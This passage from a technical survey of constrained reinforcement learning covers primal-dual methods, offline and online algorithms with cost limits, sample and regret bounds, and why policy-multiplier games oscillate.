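where G is the largest possible total cost. With η = ω/(4G²Λ), the gap falls to ω within 16Λ²G² log(m+1)/ω² rounds. Their proof counts the multiplier player's regret twice. Counting it once, as the averaging argument allows, reduces the number of rounds to a quarter, which agrees with the bound that *FIFA* (2022) gives for a modified version of the fairness algorithm.

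### How the errors add up

Suppose fitted Q iteration finds a best response to within ε_I and fitted Q evaluation estimates every value to within ε_E. Let R be the largest possible total reward. Le and colleagues' proof then gives the following bounds for the mixed policy π̄:

V_r(π̄) ≥ V_r(π*) − ω − ε_I − (2 + Λ)ε_E

V_{c,i}(π̄) ≤ b_i + 2(R + ω)/Λ + ε_E for every constraint i.

The term ω comes from the multiplier player's average regret, and ε_I comes from the policy player's imperfect responses. The evaluation error ε_E is multiplied by 2 + Λ because the payoff contains estimated costs multiplied by up to Λ. For example, if R = 1, Λ = 30, ω = 0.05, ε_I = 0.02 and ε_E = 0.01, the reward loss is at most 0.39, of which 0.32 comes from evaluation errors, and the overrun is at most 0.08.

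Most of that overrun comes from 2(R + ω)/Λ. Like the earlier crude bound for an unknown λ*, this term arises because Λ is finite, and more data does not remove it. The published theorem has R + ΛG in place of R, which would allow an overrun of 2G even for an infinite Λ, but a lemma in the proof gives the smaller term used here.

Raising Λ reduces this term but requires more data. Write V = R + ΛG for the range of the payoff. If the function class can represent every regression target exactly, then with n of order V⁴/ε², up to logarithms and a factor for the complexity of the class, both of these hold with high probability:

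ε_I ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)³ × (√β ε + 2γ^{J/2}V)

ε_E ≤ γ^{1/2}/(1−γ)^{3/2} × (√β ε + 2γ^{J/2}V/(1−γ)^{1/2}).

Here β measures how much more often, in the worst case, other policies could visit a state-action pair than the pair appears in the data. The terms containing J shrink exponentially as the number of regressions grows. If the function class cannot represent the targets exactly, each ε increases by twice the approximation error. In earlier analyses of similar methods, n had to grow as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

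For a large Λ, keeping the reward bound fixed requires ε to shrink as 1/Λ, so n must grow as Λ⁴ × Λ² = Λ⁶. Doubling Λ can therefore require 64 times as much data. The bounds also contain the factor 1/(1−γ)³, which is a million when γ = 0.99. They describe how the errors scale but are too loose to certify a practical system.

### The navigation and driving experiments

The first experiment used Frozen Lake, an 8×8 grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. A deliberately imperfect policy generated the data, which consisted of 5,000 trajectories. The limit on the probability of falling was 0.1, about three quarters of that policy's rate. The learned policy stayed within the limit in every test. It reached the goal more often than the data policy did, and about as often as an agent trained online without a limit. But the two aims hardly conflict in this task, because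 a fall ends the episode and so also keeps the agent from reaching the goal.

The theorem does not explain why the estimated gap closed quickly, although Le and colleagues take this as support for their theory. They used a step size of η = 50, whereas with Λ = 30 and G = 1 the theorem prescribes a step size of about 0.0008 and nearly a million rounds to reach a gap of 0.1.

In the second, harder experiment, a simulated racing car had to cover at least 95% of a 281-tile track. The agent received only raw 96×96-pixel images and chose among 12 combinations of steering, accelerating and braking. One constraint limited how often the car braked, and another limited how far it strayed from the centre of the lane. Each limit was 75% of the corresponding value for an agent trained online without constraints. The dataset held about 94,000 transitions from roughly 1,500 trajectories.

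The learned mixture broke the braking limit in the first few rounds but then met both limits while driving about as well as the unconstrained agent. Le and colleagues also tried fixed penalties. Least-squares policy iteration, another offline method, drove well with the multipliers their algorithm had found but did not meet the constraints. In a grid search over penalties for this method and fitted Q iteration, about 10% of the policies met both limits, all of them from fitted Q iteration. A good fixed penalty is hard to find because small changes in the penalty could change a policy's costs considerably.

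### Why restricted policy classes need mixtures

Fitted Q iteration returns deterministic policies, and strong duality can fail if the agent has to choose just one of them. In the earlier one-state example, with its limit of 0.5, an agent that must always take the same action can only take the safe one, so the constrained optimum is 0. The dual value is

min over λ of max{1 − 0.5λ, 0.5λ} = 0.5,

reached at λ = 1, which leaves a duality gap of 0.5. Allowing mixtures raises the constrained optimum to 0.5 and closes the gap. It does not change the dual value, because for a fixed multiplier a mixture never does better than the best policy on its list.

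The same argument applies to the policies that a given neural network can represent. The reward-cost pairs of mixtures of these policies form a convex set, so Slater's condition gives strong duality. This is why Le and colleagues define their problem over mixtures.

Strong duality for the mixtures does not show how their best reward compares with that of the best policy overall. The error bound that accompanies Paternain and colleagues' zero-duality-gap result helps here. Suppose the restricted class Θ matches every policy to within ε, as in that bound, and scale rewards and costs so that their totals lie between 0 and 1. Each total then changes by at most δ = ε/(1−γ), so for every multiplier

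max over Θ of L(π,λ) ≥ max over all π of L(π,λ) − (1 + λ)δ.

Now minimise both sides over λ. The left-hand side becomes the dual value D_Θ of the restricted class. The right-hand side becomes the constrained optimum for a limit tightened by δ, minus δ. If λ_δ is the optimal multiplier for the tightened limit, tightening costs at most λ_δδ in reward, and so

D_Θ ≥ V_r(π*) − (1 + λ_δ)ε/(1−γ).

By strong duality, D_Θ is also the reward of the best mixture that respects the limit. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and λ_δ = 1, this mixture earns at most 0.2 less than the best policy of any kind. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε and λ_δ, the bound rises to 2, which is uninformative when rewards cannot exceed 1.

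The bound does not guarantee that any single network is nearly optimal. In the one-state example, the dual value equals the true optimum, although neither deterministic policy is close to it. If randomising is undesirable, Le and colleagues suggest picking the policy in the mixture with the best estimated values. This would have been reasonable in the racing task because the individual policies almost always met the constraints.

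### What the data must cover

Le and colleagues' guarantee requires β to be finite, so the data must cover every state-action pair that any sequence of policies could reach. They illustrate the difficulty with a "combination lock", a row of states in which moving right leads one step further and moving left leads back to the start. With 20 states and a data policy that chooses at random, about one attempt in 524,288 reaches the end without moving left, so the data contain almost nothing about the policy that always moves right.

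*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes coverage of all policies as often too restrictive in practice. Newer work asks only that the data cover an optimal policy. If q* is the normalised occupancy measure of such a policy and q_D is the distribution of the data, the condition is

q*(s,a)/q_D(s,a) ≤ C* for every state and action.

In the one-state example, the best policy takes the risky action half the time. If 5% of the recorded actions are risky, C* is 0.5/0.05 = 10. If none are, C* is infinite. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. Records from very cautious operators can therefore be little help in learning a policy that uses its whole cost allowance.

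Le and colleagues' algorithm needs data that covers more than an optimal policy, because it must estimate the cost of every policy it tries, including ones that choose actions quite unlike those in the data.

### A game with four players

Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, avoid this by returning to the linear program over occupancy measures. They add multipliers for the conditions that make an occupancy measure consistent with the transition probabilities, and these again act as a value function. In a linear MDP with d features, the game without cost limits has three players:

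- the policy player picks π;
- the occupancy player picks u, a guess at the average features the agent will encounter;
- the value player picks ζ, the weights of a linear estimate of future reward.

The payoff f(ζ,u,π) equals the true value of π if either ζ or u is correct for π, whatever the other one is. Write ζ^π for the correct weights of π and u* for the correct features of π*. The reward lost in round k is then

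V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k) = f(ζ_k,u*,π*) − f(ζ^{π_k},u_k,π_k),

and changing one argument at a time splits it into the regrets of the policy player, the occupancy player and the value player. For cost limits, a fourth player picks multipliers with a total of at most 1 + 1/ξ, which is the Slater-gap bound plus the margin of 1 from the general theorem.

Data coverage matters only for the occupancy player. This player may choose only combinations of feature vectors that appear in the data, with weights that depend on C*. The algorithm can use the recorded next states to see where such a combination leads, so it never has to evaluate a policy far from the data. If the data cover π*, some permitted combination is close to u*, and the player can compete with that combination.

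Up to logarithmic factors, on the order of (C*)²d³/((1−γ)²ξ²ε²) samples are enough to bring the reward loss and every constraint violation below ε. Hong and Tewari can also remove the violations entirely by tightening the limits slightly, provided the data cover a second policy as well.

### Spurious saddle points

With more general function classes, a saddle point can also lead to a bad policy. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) gives an example without cost limits. The agent's first action takes it to a left-hand or a right-hand state. The left-hand state is worth 2. The right-hand state is worth 2 if the agent acts well there and 1 if it acts badly.

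The value player can choose only the true optimal value function. The occupancy player can choose either the true optimal occupancy measure or a false one, which puts no weight on the right-hand state even though its first action leads there three times out of four. At the optimal values, only suboptimal actions lower the payoff. The false measure puts no weight on these actions, so it has the same payoff as the true one and is also part of a saddle point. But it doesn't specify what to do in the right-hand state. A policy that follows it and acts at random in that state earns about 0.81, while the optimal policy earns 1.

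Zhan and colleagues (2022) ruled out such solutions by penalizing departures from the data, but this requires more data. Hong and Tewari give the required sample size as order 1/ε⁴, while the survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives it as order 1/ε⁶.

Hong and Tewari instead require the value player's class to contain the value function of every policy. The value player can then respond to any occupancy measure with the true values of the policy extracted from it, which lowers the payoff to what that policy actually earns. In the example, the false measure's payoff falls by 19%, so the false measure no longer ties with the true one.

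Their algorithm for the constrained problem again needs a sample of order 1/ε². They give the sample size as (C*)²/((1−γ)²ε²), compared with (C*)²/((1−γ)⁸ε²) for Le and colleagues, leaving out the Slater gap and the size of the function classes. A known lower bound for offline learning is C*/((1−γ)ε²). With C* = 10 and γ = 0.99, the new sample size is still a thousand times the lower bound.

Requiring the value functions of all policies is a strong assumption, and Hong and Tewari leave open whether those of a single policy would be enough. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) gives a reason for caution by proving a lower bound for unconstrained problems. In the problems it constructs, an algorithm must learn how 2m intermediate states divide into two groups, and any offline method needs at least on the order of min{√m, 1/Δ²}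 samples, where Δ is a parameter of the construction.

### The game with current offline learners

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) uses Le and colleagues' game without a separate evaluation step. The multiplier player chooses among a few fixed values, using a bandit algorithm that needs only the payoff of the value it just played. The offline learner estimates this payoff as a by-product. The convergence theorem assumes that the estimate is correct on average, so it does not resolve the difficulty of off-policy evaluation.

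The tests covered eight simulated control tasks with a strict cost limit, using five multiplier values between 0 and 5. The method was the only one of nine whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task, and it earned the highest reward among the safe methods on two. BEAR-Lag, a more conventional Lagrangian method, broke the limit on seven tasks, once by a factor of 30. But on one drone task, the new method's normalised cost over three training runs averaged 0.68, with a standard deviation of 1.18, where 1 is the limit. Because costs cannot be negative, a spread that large means at least one run exceeded the limit. To save memory, the tested version returned its last policy instead of a mixture, so the theorem about average play does not cover it.

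*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a common formulation that adds a second constraint, which limits how far the new policy can differ from the one that produced the data. This keeps the agent where its estimates are more reliable, but rules out better policies that behave very differently. The paper also considers safety in each state, which a limit on the expected total cost does not guarantee.

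## Learning in an unknown environment while acting in it

Unlike a learner with a fixed dataset, an agent that acts in its environment can try actions to find out what they do, but it may lose reward or exceed the cost limit in the process. Efroni and colleagues study this problem in the finite-horizon model. The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, and its reward regret and violation add up over all K episodes, including those it spends exploring. It may exceed the limit while it learns, as long as the total violation is sublinear in K. Two of their four algorithms solve a linear program before every episode, and the other two play the game between policies and multipliers.

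### Optimism about rewards and costs

Suppose the agent has taken action a in state s at step h n times. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average reward and cost it has observed are within about 1/√n of the true ones. The agent adds this margin to the estimated reward and subtracts it from the estimated cost. It also considers every set of transition probabilities within similar margins of the observed frequencies. With high probability, the true environment is among these plausible models in every episode. For any policy, there is then a plausible model in which its estimated reward is at least its true reward and its estimated cost is at most its true cost.

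The agent lowers its cost estimates, even for a safety limit, because the best policy π* often meets the limit exactly, and the slightest overestimate of its cost would rule it out. The agent might then choose a much worse policy or find that no policy seems to meet the limit. With lowered costs, π* stays feasible in the model throughout. If the agent picks a policy that has a higher cost than the model predicts, it gathers data on the actions it has misjudged, and their margins shrink.

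In the one-state example with a risky and a safe action, suppose only the cost of the risky action is unknown. After 25 tries the margin is 0.2, so the agent puts the cost at 0.8 instead of 1. It concludes that it can take the risky action with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which makes the true expected cost exceed the limit by 0.125. After 2,500 tries the margin is 0.02 and the overrun is about 0.01.

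### Solving a linear program in every episode

OptCMDP looks for the policy and plausible model with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost respects the limit. Write Ṽ_r(π_k) and Ṽ_c(π_k) for the estimated values of the chosen policy. Since π* is feasible in the model, Ṽ_r(π_k) is at least V_r(π*), and Ṽ_c(π_k) is at most b by construction. Hence

V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k) ≤ Ṽ_r(π_k) − V_r(π_k)

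V_c(π_k) − b ≤ V_c(π_k) − Ṽ_c(π_k).

The right-hand sides are estimation errors, and optimism makes them nonnegative. Their sums therefore bound the strong regret and the strong violation.

To see how fast the errors add up, note that the margins 1, 1/√2, …, 1/√n sum to at most 2√n. At each step h, the K visits are divided among |S||A| state-action pairs, and the margins add up to at most about 2√(|S||A|K). Over H steps this makes 2H√(|S||A|K). Errors in the transition probabilities matter more, because each can affect up to H units of future reward. They also spread over up to N next states, where N is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. This adds factors of H and √N, so the total is of order

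E = √(|S||A|NH⁴K).

The paper's stated bounds omit |A|, although |A| appears in a lemma in the proof. With 20 states, 4 actions, N = 3 and H = 10, E is about 1,550√K.

The search over policies and models is still a linear program if the unknowns are the probabilities z_h(s,a,s′) of being in s at step h, taking a and moving to s′. The margins on the transition probabilities then become linear constraints on z. But the program has about |S|²|A|H unknowns, which is a billion for 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps.

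A variant, OptCMDP-bonus, reduces this to |S||A|H, or a million. It uses the observed transition frequencies as its only model and widens the margins on rewards and costs to compensate. The wider margins can push the estimated cost of an episode far below zero, to about −√|S|H², even though true costs are never negative. The √K term in the bound stays the same, but the part that does not grow with K becomes much larger, rising from about 94,000 to 800 million in the 20-state example. Dynamic programming could cut the estimates off at zero, but Efroni and colleagues found no way to do this in a linear program.

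### OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP

The agent no longer needs to solve a linear program once a multiplier replaces the constraint. OptDual-CMDP repeats the following steps, shown here for one constraint.

1. Find the policy π_k and plausible model that maximise the estimated reward minus λ_k times the estimated cost. This is an ordinary planning problem, which backward induction solves by choosing the best action and the most favourable transition probabilities in each state.
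2. Set λ_{k+1} = max{0, λ_k + η(Ṽ_c(π_k) − b)}.
3. Run π_k for one episode and update the estimates.

The multiplier has no upper limit. The step size is η = ρ/(H√K), where ρ is a constant explained below.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP replaces full planning with a small change to the current policy. It estimates the future reward Q_r(s,a) and future cost Q_c(s,a) of each action under π_k, using the observed transition frequencies and wider margins, and cuts the estimates off so that they stay in the possible range. The next policy is

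π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(α[Q_r(s,a) − λ_kQ_c(s,a)]),

separately for every step and state. This is a mirror-descent step, and amounts to the exponential-weights method with one learner in each state. If two actions are equally likely, their values differ by 2 and α = 0.05, the better action's probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. The multiplier takes the same gradient step as before but stays in the interval [0,ρ], which keeps the payoffs in the policy update bounded.

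### Estimation error plus regret in the game

In both algorithms, the players respond to estimated payoffs. Let L̃_k be the Lagrangian with the estimated values of episode k, and define the players' regrets as

R̃_p = Σ_k [L(π*,λ_k) − L̃_k(π_k,λ_k)]

R̃_d(λ) = Σ_k [L̃_k(π_k,λ_k) − L̃_k(π_k,λ)].

As in the general proof, the payoffs L̃_k(π_k,λ_k) cancel when we add the two. Replacing the remaining estimates with true values then gives

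Σ_k [V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k)] + λ Σ_k [V_c(π_k) − b] ≤ R̃_p + R̃_d(λ) + E_r + λE_c,

where E_r is the total amount by which the agent overestimated its rewards and E_c the total by which it underestimated its costs. This is the earlier combined inequality with two estimation errors added, each of order E.

In OptDual-CMDP, R̃_p is at most zero because the policy player maximises the estimated Lagrangian over all policies and plausible models, and this maximum is at least the true payoff of π*. The multiplier player's regret against any λ up to ρ is at most about ρH√K. Setting λ = 0 bounds the reward regret by E + ρH√K, up to constants. If ρ is at least λ*, the earlier argument with λ = 2ρ bounds the violation by about (2 + 1/ρ)E + 2.5H√K.

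The policy player in OptPrimalDual-CMDP also has regret, because it moves only gradually towards a best response. The learner in each state faces payoffs between −ρH and H, and its regret over K episodes is of order (1 + ρ)H√K. Summing these regrets over the H steps with the performance difference lemma gives R̃_p of order (1 + ρ)H²√K. In the 20-state example with ρ = 10, the policy player contributes about 1,100√K, the multiplier player 100√K and the estimation error 1,550√K.

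With m constraints, the bounds are as follows, leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with K.

| Algorithm | Work before each episode | Reward bound | Violation bound | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Linear program, \|S\|²\|A\|H unknowns | E | E | Strong |
| OptCMDP-bonus | Linear program, \|S\|\|A\|H unknowns | E | E | Strong |
| OptDual-CMDP | Planning without constraints | E + ρH√(mK) | (1 + 1/ρ)√m E | Signed |
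| OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Evaluating one policy | E + (1 + mρ)H²√K | (1 + 1/ρ)√m E + mH²√K | Signed |

The two game-playing algorithms need less computation, but Efroni and colleagues could prove only signed bounds for them. A best response to λ_k may exceed the limit even in the agent's own model, as in the one-state example, so better estimates need not reduce the overrun. Efroni and colleagues left open whether an algorithm with multipliers could have strong bounds.

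### What ρ stands for

It is easy to mistake ρ for the Slater gap. In fact it is the bound on the optimal multiplier from the first section,

ρ = (V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)) / ξ,

where π̄ is a policy that satisfies the constraint with margin ξ. Reading ρ as the gap would suggest that a small gap improves the reward bound, when it usually makes ρ large and the bound worse. The factor 1 + 1/ρ is less alarming than it looks, because any larger number is also a valid bound on λ*. The designer can always choose ρ to be at least 1, which keeps the factor at 2 or below.

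The algorithms need ρ to set their step sizes. The published proof has a gap because it uses a theorem that requires ρ to be at least 2λ*, while the definition of ρ guarantees only that it is at least λ*. For OptDual-CMDP, the comparison with 2ρ repairs the proof because that algorithm does not cap its multiplier.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP can fail because, as shown earlier, a cap of exactly λ* can be too low. In the one-state example, ρ and λ* are both 1. Even if the agent knows all the rewards and costs, the multiplier reaches its cap after roughly 4√K episodes with the paper's step sizes. At that point the policy takes the risky action with probability 0.83 and stops changing, so every later episode exceeds the limit by 0.33. Raising the cap to 2ρ avoids this, and Efroni and colleagues remark that their proof technique also works with a larger cap.

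### Tightening the limit

If an algorithm's signed violation is at most C√K, its average overrun is at most C/√K. An agent can cancel this by aiming for a stricter limit, b − κ, with κ = C/√K. To see what this costs, mix π* with the strictly safe policy π̄, choosing π̄ with probability κ/ξ. The mixture's expected cost is at most

(1 − κ/ξ)b + (κ/ξ)(b − ξ) = b − κ,

so it meets the tighter limit, and it earns (κ/ξ)(V_r(π*) − V_r(π̄)) = κρ less than π*. Over K episodes the price is at most κρK = ρC√K. The reward regret is still of order √K, and the signed violation is zero.

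If the agent in the one-state example aims for 0.49 instead of 0.5 over the same 1,000 rounds, each risky round raises the multiplier by 0.051 and each safe round lowers it by 0.049. The policy player then chooses risky in exactly 500 rounds instead of 510. The signed violation of the true limit falls from 10 to 0, and the total reward falls by 10, as the formula predicts. Half of the rounds still break the limit, because tightening reduces only the total violation.

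The tighter problem has a smaller Slater gap, ξ − κ, which increases the bound on the multiplier. The bound at most doubles if κ is at most ξ/2. With C = 3,000 and ξ = 1, meeting that condition requires at least 36 million episodes.

Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, use tightening to produce a policy that respects the limits in expectation. They show that tightening lowers the optimal reward by at most κ/ξ when rewards and costs are scaled so that their discounted totals lie between −1 and 1. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to get within ε of the optimal reward, whereas the best earlier method with zero violation needed 1/ε⁵. The algorithm relies on a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample next state for any state and action. The agent can therefore learn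 about a state without travelling to it, and the guarantee covers only the final policy.

The experiment used a queue with room for five customers, in which the agent controlled both the service speed and the arrival rate. On average over 200 runs, the policy trained with tightened limits met both constraints by a margin and earned a similar reward to the policy trained without them. This was a mild test, since the discount factor of 0.5 made the effective horizon only about two steps. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) shows that tightening also works for concave objectives, again without changing the order of the reward loss.

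### How many episodes a good policy takes

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, remove the need for a simulator. Their agent learns from whole episodes, and the question is how many it needs before it can return a policy within ε of the optimal reward. If the policy may also exceed the limit by ε, the answer is on the order of

|S||A|H³/ε²

episodes, up to logarithms. This matches the known lower bound for problems without constraints, so allowing a small violation makes the constrained problem no harder to learn. If the policy must respect the limit, the number rises to

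|S||A|H⁵/(ε²ξ²),

which matches a lower bound that holds even with a generative model. For 20 states, 4 actions, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and ξ = 1, the two figures are 8 million and 800 million episodes. By comparison, the estimation error E alone would take 240 million episodes to fall to an average of 0.1.

These rates are hard to reach because the agent estimates both its model and its values from the same data, so their errors are correlated. A standard remedy for unconstrained problems relies on the optimal policy being optimal from every state, which is not true under a constraint. Liu and colleagues instead update the model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and each update uses only the data collected since the previous one. Before each episode, the agent plays many rounds of the game inside this model. In each round it finds a best response to the multiplier,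 then updates the multiplier with a gradient step. It rounds the multiplier to a grid so that the proof has to cover only finitely many values.

When small violations are allowed, the agent loosens the limit by ε/2. The original π* then satisfies the new limit with a margin of ε/2, even if no policy satisfied the original limit strictly, so the Slater gap does not appear in the first formula. When no violation is allowed, the agent tightens the limit by ξε/(2H), which lowers the reward by at most ε/2 per episode.

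These results assume a finite model, a single constraint, and known reward and cost functions, although Liu and colleagues say the last assumption is easy to drop. The algorithm also takes ξ as an input. It uses less data but more computation. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the version that allows small violations plays on the order of H⁴/ε⁴ = 100 million rounds before an episode, and it solves a planning problem in each round. The algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it has played, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

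### Large state spaces

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states, so they are useless for problems with continuous state spaces. In the linear MDPs introduced earlier, where known features determine rewards, costs and transitions, the number of features d replaces |S||A|. The margins then depend on how much data the agent has on similar feature vectors instead of on visits to the same state. According to a comparison in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Ghosh and colleagues achieve reward regret and signed violation of order √(d³K), up to powers of H. They can also reduce the signed violation to zero, but the reward regret then grows by a factor of H. Tightening the constraint would be expected to add such a factor, since λ* can be as large as H/ξ.

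In a linear-mixture model, by contrast, the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known functions of the state, action and next state, and the agent learns the weights. For example, the model could blend several simulators of the same robot. Ding and colleagues' 2021 optimistic primal-dual method for this setting has reward regret and signed violation of order dH³√K.

In a low-rank model, the transitions depend on d features that the agent must learn. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* gives an algorithm whose returned policies have reward regret and signed violation of order |A|d²√K/(1−γ)². But to learn the features, the agent must try actions that these policies would avoid. If it explores with probability k^(−p) in round k, the bound for the returned policies is of order K^(1/2+p), and acting on the exploratory choices adds a term of order K^(1−p).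 The √K rate requires p = 0, which makes the added term linear in K. The best compromise is p = 1/4, which gives a bound of order K^(3/4) for the policies the agent executes. For a robot, the difference could be collisions that happen during training but not under the returned policy.

The guarantee assumes Slater's condition and a finite list of candidate models that contains the true one. It also assumes that the agent can sample from the states a policy visits. In practice, the agent does this by resetting the environment and running the policy for a random number of steps, and the bounds do not count the rewards or costs from those steps.

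### Long-run average reward

Some tasks, such as running a data centre, never restart. The agent must then maximise its average reward per step while keeping its average cost under a limit, and regret accumulates over T steps. How fast it can learn depends on how easily it can get from one state to another. If every policy keeps returning to every state, a known algorithm for finite models has regret of order √T. A weaker assumption is that the problem is weakly communicating, which means that some policy can travel between all states except those that every policy eventually leaves for good. For finite models under this assumption, the efficient algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3), and the known method with √T regret is too slow to run in practice.

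In May 2026, *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* proved a T^(2/3) bound on both reward regret and signed violation for weakly communicating linear models, improving on the previous best rate of T^(3/4). Its algorithm divides the T steps into artificial episodes, plays the primal-dual game in each, and limits how much the estimated values can differ between states. The analysis assumes that the features, the Slater gap, and the reward and cost functions are known, though the paper notes that the results extend to unknown rewards and costs.

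The proof relies on strong duality, which is harder to establish here because the achievable occupancy measures may not form a convex set. Suppose there are two states, and the agent can stay in its current state or switch to the other. Spending half the time in each state while always staying satisfies the linear equations for an occupancy measure, but no policy achieves it, because an agent that always stays never leaves its starting state. A policy that switches with a tiny probability can come arbitrarily close. In general, the achievable set is missing only some boundary points of the set that the linear equations describe, and points in the interior come arbitrarily close to the constrained optimum. No corners are missing, and a linear objective always has a maximum at a corner, so the best response to any multiplier has the same payoff as in the full linear program. The problem over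 achievable measures therefore has the same value as the linear program, and the game works as before.

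## When violations cancel out: oscillating policies and strong regret

The 1,000-round run that illustrated the general theorem has a signed violation of only 10 but a strong violation of 255, because the policy player alternates between risky and safe rounds. Each of the 490 safe rounds earns 0.5 less than the best policy, so the strong regret is 245.

The strong violation and the strong regret add up to 500 for any player that picks one action for certain in each round, since every round adds 0.5 to one total or the other. A player that best-responds with deterministic policies therefore cannot keep both totals sublinear in this example, whatever values the multiplier takes. This affects Efroni and colleagues' OptDual-CMDP, whose planning step returns deterministic policies. Their OptPrimalDual-CMDP changes its policy gradually, but in general it does not settle on a fixed policy such as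 x = 0.5 either.

### Why the players circle the saddle point

Suppose the policy player uses exponential weights and both players have the same small step size η. In each round the policy player multiplies the odds x/(1−x) by exp(η(1 − λ)), and the multiplier λ changes by η(x − 0.5). While x is above 0.5, λ rises. Once λ passes 1, x starts to fall, but λ keeps rising until x is back at 0.5. By then λ is at its highest, so x continues to fall below 0.5. This makes λ fall too, and once λ drops below 1, x starts to rise again.

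A potential function shows that this never dies down. Let D_k be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π* and π_k, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. In the example it equals −½ ln(4x(1−x)). Define

Φ_k = D_k + ½(λ_k − λ*)².

In one round, the policy player's move changes D_k by about η(1 − λ_k)(x − 0.5), and the multiplier player's move changes the other term of Φ by about η(λ_k − 1)(x − 0.5). These changes cancel, so with very small steps Φ stays constant and the players follow a closed loop around the saddle point. If they start at x = 0.5 and λ = 0, then Φ = 0.5, the multiplier swings between 0 and 2, and x swings between about 0.10 and 0.90.

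Over a full loop the multiplier returns to where it started, so x averages exactly 0.5. The mixed policy is nearly optimal and both players have low regret, yet the current policy exceeds the limit for half of every loop. Larger steps widen the loop slightly because the changes in Φ no longer cancel exactly. Smaller steps only slow the players down. Similarly, in Müller and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the learning rate affected how fast the policies oscillated but not how far.

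### What a strong bound guarantees

If the strong violation over K episodes is at most V, then at most V/ε episodes can have a policy that exceeds the limit by ε or more, because each adds at least ε to the total. For example, with V = 100√K and ε = 0.1, the policy exceeds the limit by 0.1 or more in at most 10% of the first 100 million episodes, and at most 1% of the first 10 billion. A bound on the signed violation does not limit the number of such episodes in this way.

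The agent can also aim to respect the true limit in most episodes by tightening it, as in the previous section. Suppose the strong violation is of order K^α and the agent tightens the limit by κ = K^((α−1)/2). A policy that breaks the true limit then breaks the tightened one by more than κ, which can happen in at most K^α/κ = K^((1+α)/2) episodes, up to constants. With α = 1/2, this is K^(3/4). The agent gives up reward of the same order by tightening the limit.

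No bound of this kind guarantees that every episode is safe. Müller and colleagues point out that, without extra information, an agent in an unknown environment must try an action at least once to know that it is unsafe.

Last-iterate convergence, which means that the errors of the latest policy go to zero, is a stronger property. It implies that the strong totals are sublinear, but the converse is false. An algorithm that exceeds the limit by 0.5 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a strong violation of about 0.5√K, yet its policies never converge, and a user who stops training at one of those episodes gets an unsafe policy.

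### A penalty that grows with the overrun

OptCMDP already has strong bounds of order √K, but it solves a large linear program before every episode. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave the first such bounds for a method with multipliers. Their algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, uses an augmented Lagrangian. In each episode the policy player maximises

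V_r(π) − [λ_k + η_k(V_c(π) − b)]₊² / (2η_k),

using optimistic estimates of the values, and the multiplier becomes λ_{k+1} = [λ_k + η_k(V_c(π_k) − b)]₊. Each additional unit of overrun now costs more than the last, so a policy between the two extremes can be the only best response.

In the one-state example, the policy player chooses x = 0.5 + (1 − λ)/η, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 and η = 10, it chooses x = 0.6. The multiplier then rises to 10 × 0.1 = 1, which is λ*, and in the next round the policy player chooses x = 0.5. Large steps help here, whereas in the ordinary game they make the oscillation worse. By the update rule, the estimated overrun in episode k is at most (λ_{k+1} − λ_k)/η_k. The proof shows that the multipliers grow at most in proportion to k, so step sizes that grow as k^2.5 keep the overruns small.

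The strong regret and strong violation are both of the same order as for OptCMDP, up to logarithms and terms that do not grow with √K. But the agent must start with a policy that strictly satisfies the constraints, and it must know a lower bound on that policy's margin. For example, a racing team might have a slow driver that stays well inside the track. The agent follows the starting policy for an initial period so that its estimated models also give the policy a margin. For 20 states, 4 actions, H = 10, three possible next states and a margin of 1, the formula for the length of this period gives about 10 million episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms.

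The squared term also means that finding the policy is no longer an ordinary planning problem. The paper uses the Frank–Wolfe method to replace it with a series of ordinary planning problems. With the theorem's step sizes and accuracies, the number of these problems in episode k grows as k⁵, so the method is efficient only compared with harder alternatives.

### Damping the oscillation

Müller and colleagues' 2024 algorithm needs neither a safe policy nor a planning step. It changes the game's payoff to

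L_τ(π,λ) = L(π,λ) + τ(entropy of π + ½λ²),

where the entropy is the expected sum of −log π_h(a|s) over an episode. The policy player gains from randomising, and the multiplier player, who minimises, loses from choosing a large multiplier. With one constraint the multiplier update becomes

λ_{k+1} = (1 − ητ)λ_k + η(V_c(π_k) − b), cut back to [0,Λ],

and the policy update is the one in OptPrimalDual-CMDP with −τ log π_k added to the reward. Each update pulls the multiplier a little towards zero and the policy a little towards uniform play, which acts like friction.

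The new game has a single saddle point, (π*_τ, λ*_τ). Measured from there, the potential no longer stays constant. In a known environment it satisfies, roughly,

Φ_{k+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)Φ_k + η²C,

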